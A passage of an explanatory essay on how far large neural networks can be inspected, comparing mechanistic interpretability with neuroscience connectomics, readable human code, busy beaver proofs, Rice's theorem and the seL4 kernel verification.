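# How far large neural network computations can be made open to human inspection

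## What it means to inspect a computation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. Programmers write these operations, but training sets most of the numbers used in the multiplications, which are called weights or parameters. One network can produce fluent English while another with the same code but different weights produces gibberish. The weights start out random, and an automatic procedure adjusts them a little at a time, over a huge number of examples, to improve the outputs. Developers design this process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

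Large language models, which run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known large neural networks. Anyone with a copy of one can print every weight, record every intermediate number and change any of them, but may still be unable to explain how the model arrives at its answers. The field of interpretability tries to find such explanations. How far it can succeed depends partly on what it means to inspect a computation, which is easier to define once the computation has been described.

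### From a prompt to the next word

Most large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for them. These models take some text, such as the prompt "So long and thanks for all" used in teaching material from Stanford University (2025), and compute a probability for every word that could come next.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose there are six here, one per word. For each token, the program looks up a row in a large table of weights called the embedding. That row is a list of numbers, hundreds in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these lists, one per text position, the residual stream. Every later step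 before the final readout adds to them.

The adding happens in layers, and each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions, and it is the only way "thanks" can affect what comes after "all". At the last position, which holds the list for "all", several attention heads work side by side. Each head multiplies that list by a matrix of weights to get a short "query", and multiplies the lists at this and all earlier positions by a second matrix to get "keys". The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets; the shares add up to one. The head then blends a third set of lists, the "values", in those proportions, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the list for "all".

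The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's list by a matrix to get a longer one, typically four times as long, and applies a simple function to each entry, such as turning negative numbers into zero. It then multiplies the result by another matrix to restore the original length and adds it to the stream. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 such layers. After the last one, a final table of weights converts the list at "all" into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, say "the", appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for each further token.

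The numbers that appear along the way are activations. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations are new each time. And since layers only ever add to the stream, the final list at a position is an exact sum:

final list = embedding + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLPs added

This lets researchers start by asking how much each component contributed to the score for "the" (leaving aside some rescaling of the lists along the way). The terms of the sum are exact, but they aren't independent, because what a late MLP adds depends on what earlier components have already added.

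### Access, legibility and verification

Someone who asks to inspect such a program might want access, legibility, or verification. Access is the ability to measure and change every part of the program. Legibility means that a person can read a part, or a description of the whole, and understand what it does. Verification means proving that the program satisfies an exactly stated requirement (a specification), whether or not anybody understands why it does.

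Philosophers have mostly worked on the gap between the first two. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the weights of a trained network as "available to inspection (though not surveyable)". Something is surveyable if a person can follow it as a whole. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly argues that people can look at all the weights, perhaps billions of them, but cannot tell from them which algorithm the network carries out. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) extends the argument to training. Designers have full access to the learning process but may still not understand how the network learns, so restricted access cannot be the whole problem.

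Complete access to a network's weights does not guarantee an understanding of what it does, even when the network is very small. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP, and its matrices hold 8,320 weights. A person could read all of a network's weights aloud, one a second, in about two hours and twenty minutes, and would very probably still have no idea what the network does.

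Gross and colleagues worked out what the head does. It gives more attention to larger numbers. Increasing a number by one multiplies its share of attention relative to the others by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attended to into the output. The order of the four numbers makes practically no difference. People can understand this account without seeing the weights, but it proves nothing. Taken at face value, it implies that the network is always right, whereas average accuracy was 99.92 per cent, or about 13,000 mistakes over the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Some of these mistakes may occur when the largest number is close to the others. For example, a 50 alongside three 49s gets only about 53 per cent of the attention. Others may involve numbers below about seven, which the head copies less cleanly.

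The simplest way to prove how well the network performs is to run it on all 16.8 million inputs and count the correct outputs. The result is exact, but the method uses only inputs and outputs, not the weights, so it reveals nothing about attention or copying. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which this was feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, far too many to test. Verifying a large model therefore requires a shorter method that uses its structure. It also requires a specification, and "output the largest of the four numbers" is an unusually good one. Defining honest advice exactly would be much harder.

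### Scale

Large language models have billions of weights, and some have trillions. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 31,700 years.

Following the computation would be harder than reading the weights. In a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, each weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* and a guide from the research group EleutherAI therefore both give a rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token. The rule leaves out the matching of queries with keys, which grows with the length of the text. By this rule, a model with a trillion weights performs two trillion operations to produce one token and a quadrillion to produce an answer of 500 tokens. Some large models send each token through only some of their weights, which reduces the number of operations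 but not the number of weights to read. There are also many activations to inspect. Recording a stream 10,000 numbers wide after each of 100 layers produces a million numbers per text position, not counting those inside the heads and MLPs.

Before interpreting activations, a reader has to find out what their meaningful units are, and this is arguably a bigger obstacle than size. Elhage and colleagues observe that if one rotated the residual stream, mixing all its coordinates together, and adjusted the matrices around it to match, the model would behave the same way even though the numbers in the stream had changed. So there is no reason to expect the 512th number in the list for "thanks" to mean anything by itself.

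### Features, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires such work to study the network's internals and to establish causes by changing something, rather than stop at correlations.

Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that each stand for one concept or property. A single neuron (one entry in the MLP's longer list) occasionally stands for roughly one concept, but more often it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers commonly attribute this to superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. Many of them therefore look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across many activations, and its strength can be measured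 on any input. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict whether the concept is present, and that changing this strength affect the behaviour that goes with the concept. They do not require that people have a word for the concept, although nearly all the research so far concerns concepts that people readily understand.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the four-number network, the circuit is almost the whole network. One group of matrices sets the attention shares, and another copies what those shares select. In a large model, a circuit is a small part of a very large graph.

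Researchers test claims about both by intervention, which means changing an activation, letting the rest of the computation run as usual, and observing the output. One kind, ablation, removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. To check that order makes no difference, Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, and average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Another kind, patching, inserts activations recorded on a different input. One could run "So long and sorry for all", record the activations at "sorry" in some layer, substitute them for those at "thanks" in the original prompt, and see whether the probability of "the" changes.

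Researchers need to establish that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they replace everything outside the circuit with activations from another input. Barez and colleagues report that circuits rarely pass both tests while staying small, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. Even if removing a part changes nothing, that part may still have contributed to the behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes researchers switching off one part of a model, after which other parts took over its functions.

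### What a good explanation must do

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers the most explicit standard. It defines explanations in mechanistic interpretability as those that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

An explanation is model-level if it concerns the network and not the software around it. The network outputs a set of probabilities, and the code that picks a word from them, appends it and perhaps calls a search engine belongs to a larger system. An explanation based on the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before its answer is therefore system-level. Users deal with systems, so even a perfect model-level explanation may leave much of what they see unexplained, a limit that Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept. An explanation is ontic if it refers to things really present in the network, as opposed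 to convenient fictions that happen to predict well. It is causal-mechanistic if it traces an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. A correlation does not qualify, and neither does "This head is for finding the largest number", which names a purpose but leaves out the steps. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. The claim that order makes no difference was falsifiable because Gross and colleagues would have had to give it up if accuracy had collapsed when they removed the position information.

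Such an explanation can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't closely match what the network actually computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. When the explanation is run as an algorithm, its values at each layer should be close to the network's activations at that layer for the inputs in question. For example, the four-number network could be explained as a program that sorts the numbers and returns the last one. This explanation would agree with the network on about 99.92 per cent of inputs, but it would be false because nothing in the network sorts. Such an error does the most harm on untested inputs, where the explanation and the network may give different outputs even if they have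 always agreed before.

Not all researchers use this standard. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability still share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Sharkey and colleagues use a looser test, in which understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. A circuit that explains 70 per cent of a behaviour would fail a strict demand for an unbroken causal chain, but Sharkey and colleagues could accept it if it helped someone correct a fault.

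It seems best to treat the stricter definition as a target that may be out of reach for some networks, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard it as a conjecture that humans can understand what networks learn. They also accept that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for. A rough account may be enough for nudging a model's behaviour but useless for guaranteeing it. For example, "Attend to the larger numbers and copy them" predicts nearly every output of the four-number network, but it does not pick out the 13,000 or so inputs on which the network fails.

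## What can be measured in a brain and in an artificial network

Neuroscientists have tried for more than a century to explain how networks of cells produce behaviour, but for most of that time they could record from only a few cells at once. Researchers who study artificial networks can record the activity of every unit. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists this and other advantages of studying artificial networks and argues that interpretability researchers should exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". Its examples come mostly from image-recognition networks, and some of the advantages are smaller in large language models.

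### Access, item by item

**Recording.** A program can save every activation in a network, without noise, on as many inputs as the researcher likes. Among animals, researchers have probably come closest to this in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Randi, Sharma and colleagues recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in its head (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They measured activity indirectly by tracking calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues used the same technique on about 76,000 neurons of one mouse (*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, 2025). They needed 14 scans over about a week, so they never observed most of those neurons at the same moment.

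Recording a large model also produces an unwieldy amount of data. At a million numbers per token, the residual stream for a billion tokens would fill about two petabytes, roughly as much as Bae and colleagues collected when they later imaged the same piece of brain with electron microscopes. But a researcher can delete the model recording and make it again by rerunning the model on the same text.

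**Repeating an experiment.** Bae and colleagues showed their mouse the same six film clips ten times per scan to find out how reliably its neurons responded. Responses were unreliable when the mouse wasn't engaged. In the worm, stimulating one neuron affected a second neuron only some of the time, and occasionally the effect changed from excitation to inhibition. In an artificial network, the same input gives the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences when the hardware adds numbers in a different order.

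**Connections and their strengths.** A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, through junctions called synapses. To map about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, Bae and colleagues cut the tissue into 27,972 slices over 12 days, with people watching the machine around the clock, and then ran five electron microscopes for about six months. Such a map shows where the synapses are, but it doesn't directly show how strongly one neuron drives another, and it doesn't always show whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. An artificial network's weights give the connections between its units, along with the strength of each connection and whether it is positive or negative.

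Olah adds that many artificial neurons share their weights. An image network repeats the same detector at every place in the picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough that studying each one by hand was realistic. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons. Transformers also reuse their weights at every text position, but GPT-3 still has about 4.7 million distinct MLP neurons.

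Neuroscientists can switch chosen neurons on or off with light after modifying them genetically, a technique called optogenetics. Researchers can alter part of an artificial network without such preparation. Olah describes work in which switching off certain neurons removed trees and windows from the pictures a network generated. In another project, researchers rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and spliced it back in.

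A neuroscientist can study a particular neuron only for a short time, because probes have to come out and animals die. Anyone who loads a copy of InceptionV1 will find the same car detector, which Olah and his collaborators call 4c:447. However, companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders can't examine them in this way. New models also replace old ones within months, and it isn't clear how much knowledge of one carries over to the next.

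**Designing inputs.** In feature visualisation, researchers learn what an artificial neuron responds to by starting with an image of random noise and adjusting its pixels step by step to make the neuron respond more strongly. If a complete dog's head appears, the neuron detects dogs' heads, and if only an eye appears, it probably detects eyes. Neuroscientists can't calculate how to adjust the pixels for a living neuron, so they train an artificial network to imitate the recorded neurons and optimise images for the imitation. Olah doubted that this could establish causes, since an image might contain details that excite only the imitation. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) reports that such images have since passed tests in live mice. That answers part of his objection, although an image can pass even if some of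 its details are unnecessary. The method is less convenient for language models, because a token can't change by a small amount as a pixel can.

Olah also mentions the moral advantage of not having to weigh his experiments against the suffering of animals. But he thinks it is worth asking whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral consideration themselves.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

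A well-known experiment helps explain why extensive access to a system can bring little understanding of it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip. Engineers already understand the chip completely, so the researchers could check whether the methods gave the right answers.

The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved its casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. Programmers had used this map to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal whose three behaviours were starting up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

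A satisfying explanation of a chip would resemble the one that engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation such as adding two stored numbers, and moves on to the next instruction. It adds the numbers using adders, which are made of logic gates, which are in turn made of transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after an injury to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by removing each transistor in turn and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. Some of these were necessary only for *Donkey Kong*, and the usual reasoning from brain injuries would treat them as specific to that game.

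Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that one game happens to use during start-up and another does not, so none is specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Adding a fourth game would probably change the list. The difference between *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* lies in the program in memory, which the experiment did not alter.

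Other methods also gave results that were partly right but misleading. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording display has a direct role in setting brightness. A statistical method for inferring which regions influence which correctly found that the chip's registers (small stores for numbers) affect its accumulator (the store for results), but in *Pitfall* it missed the equally real influence of the accumulator on the registers. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but finding them explains little about how the chip processes information.

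The test was arguably unfair. Jonas and Kording call it a check on the "naïve use" of these methods, and warn against generalising from processors to brains. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so they observed only the start-up. They also think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come close to that condition, for example by comparing two prompts that differ in one word.

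The chip should also have been easy to analyse because its designers gave it a tidy hierarchy. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised as such a hierarchy. The same is true of a large trained network.

### What wiring diagrams predict

The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes mechanistic interpretability as a sort of connectomics for artificial systems, so it matters how much animal connectomes have explained.

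The oldest connectome, or wiring map, is that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Randi and colleagues tested how well this wiring predicts neurons' effects on one another by activating neurons one at a time with light and measuring the responses of the others. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable effect in 6 per cent. They then simulated the experiment, taking the strengths of the connections from the connectome and their signs from gene expression. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but agreement over all pairs was poor. The R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate.

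Part of the reason is that worm neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that drift to other neurons, including some to which they have no direct connection. When Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the results came closer to the predictions, though agreement was still poor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of one such signalling network, which is densely connected. The missing strengths and signs of the connections are another part of the reason. Choosing the values that best fitted the measurements improved the agreement, but again not enough.

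Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of an adult female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) uses this map to build a simple simulation. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The simulation treats all neurons as identical and has one adjustable number for the whole brain.

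When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in their simulation of a fly's brain, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. They also compared 164 of the simulation's predictions with experiments on flies, and 91 per cent were right.

That figure makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is. Many of the predictions came from a screen of 106 types of neuron, which tested whether activating each type would make the fly extend its proboscis. Only 14 types did, so always answering "no" would have been right 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for the simulation. Its accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84 per cent. Some of those predictions were discoveries. For example, it correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons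 previously thought to attract flies would suppress feeding.

Every neuron in the simulation is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, and the simulation got some inhibitory neurons wrong. It also omits wireless signalling, and it missed the role of a neuron that seems to depend on such signalling. Shiu and colleagues expect the simulation to do badly on circuits where spontaneous firing or wireless signalling matters a lot. Its successes come from two short, well-studied pathways, feeding and antennal grooming, and don't show that the wiring would predict a fly's behaviour in general.

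In 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated brain controlling a simulated body. Two weeks later a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton made a virtual fly walk using a simulation of the worm's connectome instead of a fly's. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, both projects used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts an artificial network by trial and error until the body moves as desired. In Brunton's version, the trained network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. Walking is therefore weak evidence that the simulated brain works like a fly's. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly was not a "full blown copy".

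In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons (IlSoftware.it, *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*). Within days, hobbyists had connected it to video games. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most of those with available code don't form a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration was trained on a single piece of music, barely uses its visual input, and fails on other tracks.

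In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. Bae and colleagues have since come fairly close in the mouse, mapping more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses as well as recording neurons' activity. Ding and colleagues used these data to study which neurons connect. They traced the outgoing branches of only 148 neurons, because tracing by hand is slow. They then compared the neurons these branches connected to with others that the branches came within five thousandths of a millimetre of but did not connect to. Neurons that responded to similar features were more likely to connect. Covering a similar part of the visual field made no difference once the researchers had allowed for how close the branches came.

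This regularity is real, but it is a tendency across thousands of pairs and doesn't show what a given neuron computes. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network that predicts how individual neurons will respond to a new video. It learned from recordings of mouse neurons, without using their wiring. The network gives neuroscientists predictions, but they then have to explain how it works too.

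Researchers disagree about whether that is progress. The philosopher Chirimuuta quotes the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who worries that "wishful thinking has replaced the conceptual drive behind experiments". Jain and Lichtman (2026), by contrast, expect AI to help create a new, function-based definition of "understanding" the brain.

### What brains have in their favour

Brains are easier to study in other ways. A surgeon who stimulates part of an awake patient's brain can ask what the patient felt. People's reports about themselves are often wrong, especially about why they did something, but the patient's experiences probably resemble the surgeon's. A language model can also answer questions about itself, but it learned to do so from what people wrote about themselves, so a fluent answer is weaker evidence that anything inside the model matches it.

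People also share a psychology with those who judge them. A teacher can learn a lot from a few wrong answers because pupils who make the same mistake usually have the same misunderstanding, and the teacher may once have had it too. Nobody has comparable experience with a model released last month, which may give the same wrong answer for a reason that would never occur to a person.

Neuroscientists can also draw on a long record of behaviour and injury. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still got better with practice at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. Neuroscientists learned much more from this than they could have from the *Donkey Kong* transistors, because psychologists had tasks that separated one kind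 of memory from another. Because the same regions do roughly the same jobs in different people, doctors can also use what they learn from one patient's injury to understand other patients.

Some of this order may have a physical cause. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* suggests that brains are under pressure to keep computations concentrated in space and time because widespread activity uses energy. Ordinary training does not penalize spreading a computation across an artificial network. But Jonas and Kording stress that knowing where something happens is only a start, and healthy brain regions can take over from damaged ones. Most of the brain's advantages help people predict and judge one another, but they have done much less to explain how neurons produce a thought.

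### Whether fast experiments change the outlook

Pessimists about interpretability can argue from biology that a model with a trillion weights will stay at least as hard to explain as a worm with 300 neurons. Evolution and training both keep whatever works, whether or not people can understand it, and both produce systems with a great many interacting parts. Biologists have been at work far longer than interpretability researchers, and they still cannot use the worm's wiring to predict how signals will spread through it.

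Olah's list suggests the reply that biologists made slow progress because their experiments are slow, expensive and noisy. The worm is a poor guide to artificial networks because much of what its connectome lacks is either in a network's weights, like the strengths and signs of connections, or doesn't exist in artificial networks, like wireless signals. Researchers can often find out within minutes that an idea about a network is wrong and try another. Those who share a model can also build on each other's findings about the same neurons, which no two laboratories can do with a mouse.

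This seems right about the worm, but the microprocessor is harder to dismiss. Jonas and Kording had complete data and could run any experiment they liked, yet they still learned little from the standard methods. Fast experiments help reject wrong hypotheses, but somebody has to think of the right one. Jonas and Kording say that if scientists could guess the brain's structure, testing the guess would be reasonably easy, but that if the brain isn't simple, guessing and testing may never find it. The same could be true of a large network. Some processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shorter way to predict the result than to run every step, and faster experiments would not help with that.

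Similarities between artificial networks and brains could also help people understand both. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah reports that separately trained image networks learn the same features, connected in the same way. Some match what neuroscientists have found in the early stages of human vision. He and his colleagues also found "multimodal" neurons of a kind previously seen only in people. If this holds widely, an explanation of part of one network might apply to other networks, and perhaps to brains. But his examples come from vision and don't show whether language models also share ways of planning or reasoning.

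The argument from biology gives good reason to doubt that more data alone will explain large networks, but it doesn't show that explanation is impossible. Gross and colleagues found the method used by a network with 8,320 weights, though a model with a trillion weights has about 120 million times as many. The microprocessor is the only comparably complex system discussed here that anyone understands at every level, and engineers understand it because a small team designed it.

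## Reading and verifying programs written by people

Engineers can explain the MOS 6502 microprocessor because its designers had a purpose for each part. They can explain most software for the same reason. Programmers write source code, the text that a computer translates into instructions it can run, partly for the colleagues who will change it later.

### What makes source code legible

Suppose a bank's software contains the line "if withdrawal > balance, refuse". Someone who has never seen the program can guess what this line does and why it is there. If a programmer replaced the names with x1, x2 and f7, the program would behave as before, but a reader would know only that the line compares two numbers. Comments explain what the code leaves out. Dividing a program into modules lets a reader study the part that handles withdrawals and rely on short descriptions of the rest. Readers can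 also ask what the designer intended. They might not recognise a line that lets a balance fall below zero as a mistake unless they know this must never happen.

Knowing what a program is meant to do helps even a reader who can follow every line. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested the model Claude Mythos 5 on source code containing 21 known bugs in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that, by writing informal proofs of correctness, the model found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out the rules for itself and all 21 when it was told which rule to check. With ordinary code review, it found 11 without being told the rule and 20 when told. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs from training, but that would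 have helped it in both conditions. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of knowing intent, because a maintainer who knows all the rules still doesn't know which one the code breaks.

The hand-written part of a neural network is as readable as any other good code. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT defines a transformer in about 300 lines of Python, with sensible names for the attention and MLP parts. This code can run OpenAI's GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights. The weights determine almost everything the model does, but they have no comments or meaningful names. They are divided into layers and heads, but training doesn't require each one to have a single job. Developers intend the model as a whole to do certain things, such as give helpful answers, but nobody chose the value of any particular weight.

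Like trained networks, programs written by people can be hard to understand. In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, a program made of hand-written if-then rules, to configure its customers' computer orders. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had about 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. An engineer could read any one rule, but whether it applied depended on what other rules had already done.

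Decision trees similarly become hard to interpret when many are combined. A single tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower earns more than a certain amount. More accurate models combine the predictions of many trees. With 500 trees and six questions along each path, a prediction depends on the answers to 3,000 questions, out of as many as 31,500 in the model. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman, who developed a popular method of this kind called random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F.

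### A ten-entry program that took decades to settle

Even a program short enough to memorise can be hard to understand. A Turing machine is a very simple imaginary computer with a tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. For each combination of state and symbol, its program specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Here is the entire program of a machine with five states:

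| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, enter B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, enter D |
| E | write 1, go right, halt | write 0, go left, enter A |

If the tape starts with nothing but zeros, this machine runs for 47,176,870 steps and then halts. Nobody would guess that from the table, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2020 survey, *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, gives a better description. The machine in effect repeatedly transforms a number x, starting from 0. If x is divisible by three, it becomes (5x + 18)/3. If x leaves a remainder of one, it becomes (5x + 22)/3. If x leaves a remainder of two, the machine halts. The sequence begins 0, 6, 16, 34,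 64 and reaches 12,284 after fourteen changes, where the machine halts. This explains the run well, but the only obvious way to find out when it will end is still to do the arithmetic.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a candidate for the five-state "busy beaver", the five-state Turing machine that runs longest among those that eventually halt. In 1990, the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the winner. An online collaboration did so in 2024, as Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*.

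The collaborators had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Running a machine can show that it halts, but not that it never will, since it might stop at the next step. They therefore wrote "deciders", each of which can prove that many different machines run forever. Most deciders look for a set of configurations (tape contents, head position and state) that includes every configuration the machine can reach but none in which it halts. The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines starts to repeat itself only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Another, Skelet #17, is the subject of Xu's *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (2024), and the computer-checked proof that it never halts is almost 7,000 lines long.

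Brady had settled the four-state case in 1983, partly by inspection. For the last few machines he studied long printouts of their runs, and wrote that it was "determined to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. Until the new proof confirmed this, readers had to trust his judgement or repeat his work.

Somewhat larger machines can encode famous mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues mention one with 25 states that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Knowing whether it halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. A programmer could understand every line of such a search without knowing whether it halts.

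### What Rice's theorem rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in 1953. His theorem concerns properties of the function that a program computes, which means what it outputs for each input, if anything. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Write φₚ for the function that program p computes, and let P be any set of computable functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them. Then:

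no algorithm can take an arbitrary program p, always halt, and correctly answer whether φₚ is in P

The programs must be in a language that can express every computation, as ordinary programming languages can if memory is unlimited.

The proof turns any such algorithm into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether a program outputs the word "attack" for at least one input. To find out whether a program M halts on input x, one would write a new program that runs M on x and then outputs "attack". The new program outputs "attack" exactly when M halts on x, so the algorithm would decide whether M halts, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same construction works for every other non-trivial property if the last step is replaced with a program that has the property, or with one that lacks it when programs that never output anything have the property.

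This theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs and methods that are sometimes inconclusive, such as the busy beaver deciders. It also doesn't apply to questions about limited runs. Anyone can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for that many steps. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that complete knowledge of a large network's behaviour is impossible, although critics of interpretability sometimes cite it to argue this.

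A transformer performs a fixed number of operations for each token and always finishes. If its prompts have a maximum length, it has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle one could check any exactly stated property of its outputs by trying them all, as Gross and colleagues did with their four-number network. A large model has far too many possible prompts for this, but a cleverer proof can require far less computation, just as the deciders settled infinite runs with finite work. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if a model runs in a loop with unlimited external memory, because such a system can simulate any program, but the theorem still doesn't rule out proofs about one particular system.

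### The proof of seL4

Formal verification usually means writing a specification and a proof in a language exact enough for a program called a proof checker to confirm every step. One of its best-known successes is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described the proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009).

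The kernel's developers began with a specification of about 4,900 lines, which defines what each kernel operation should do, with little detail about how. They then wrote a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into a second, more detailed description in the checker's language. Next, they rewrote the kernel by hand in 8,700 lines of C, which runs faster than Haskell, avoiding features of C that are hard to reason about. Another tool translated the C into logic.

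The proof shows that the C code can do only what the detailed description allows, and that the detailed description allows only what the specification allows. For each pair of neighbouring levels, the team defined which states of one match which states of the other, then proved that any operation that starts in matching states also ends in them. This is true only of states that can occur, so the team also had to prove many invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. For example, a pointer to a certain kind of object must always lead to an object of that kind.

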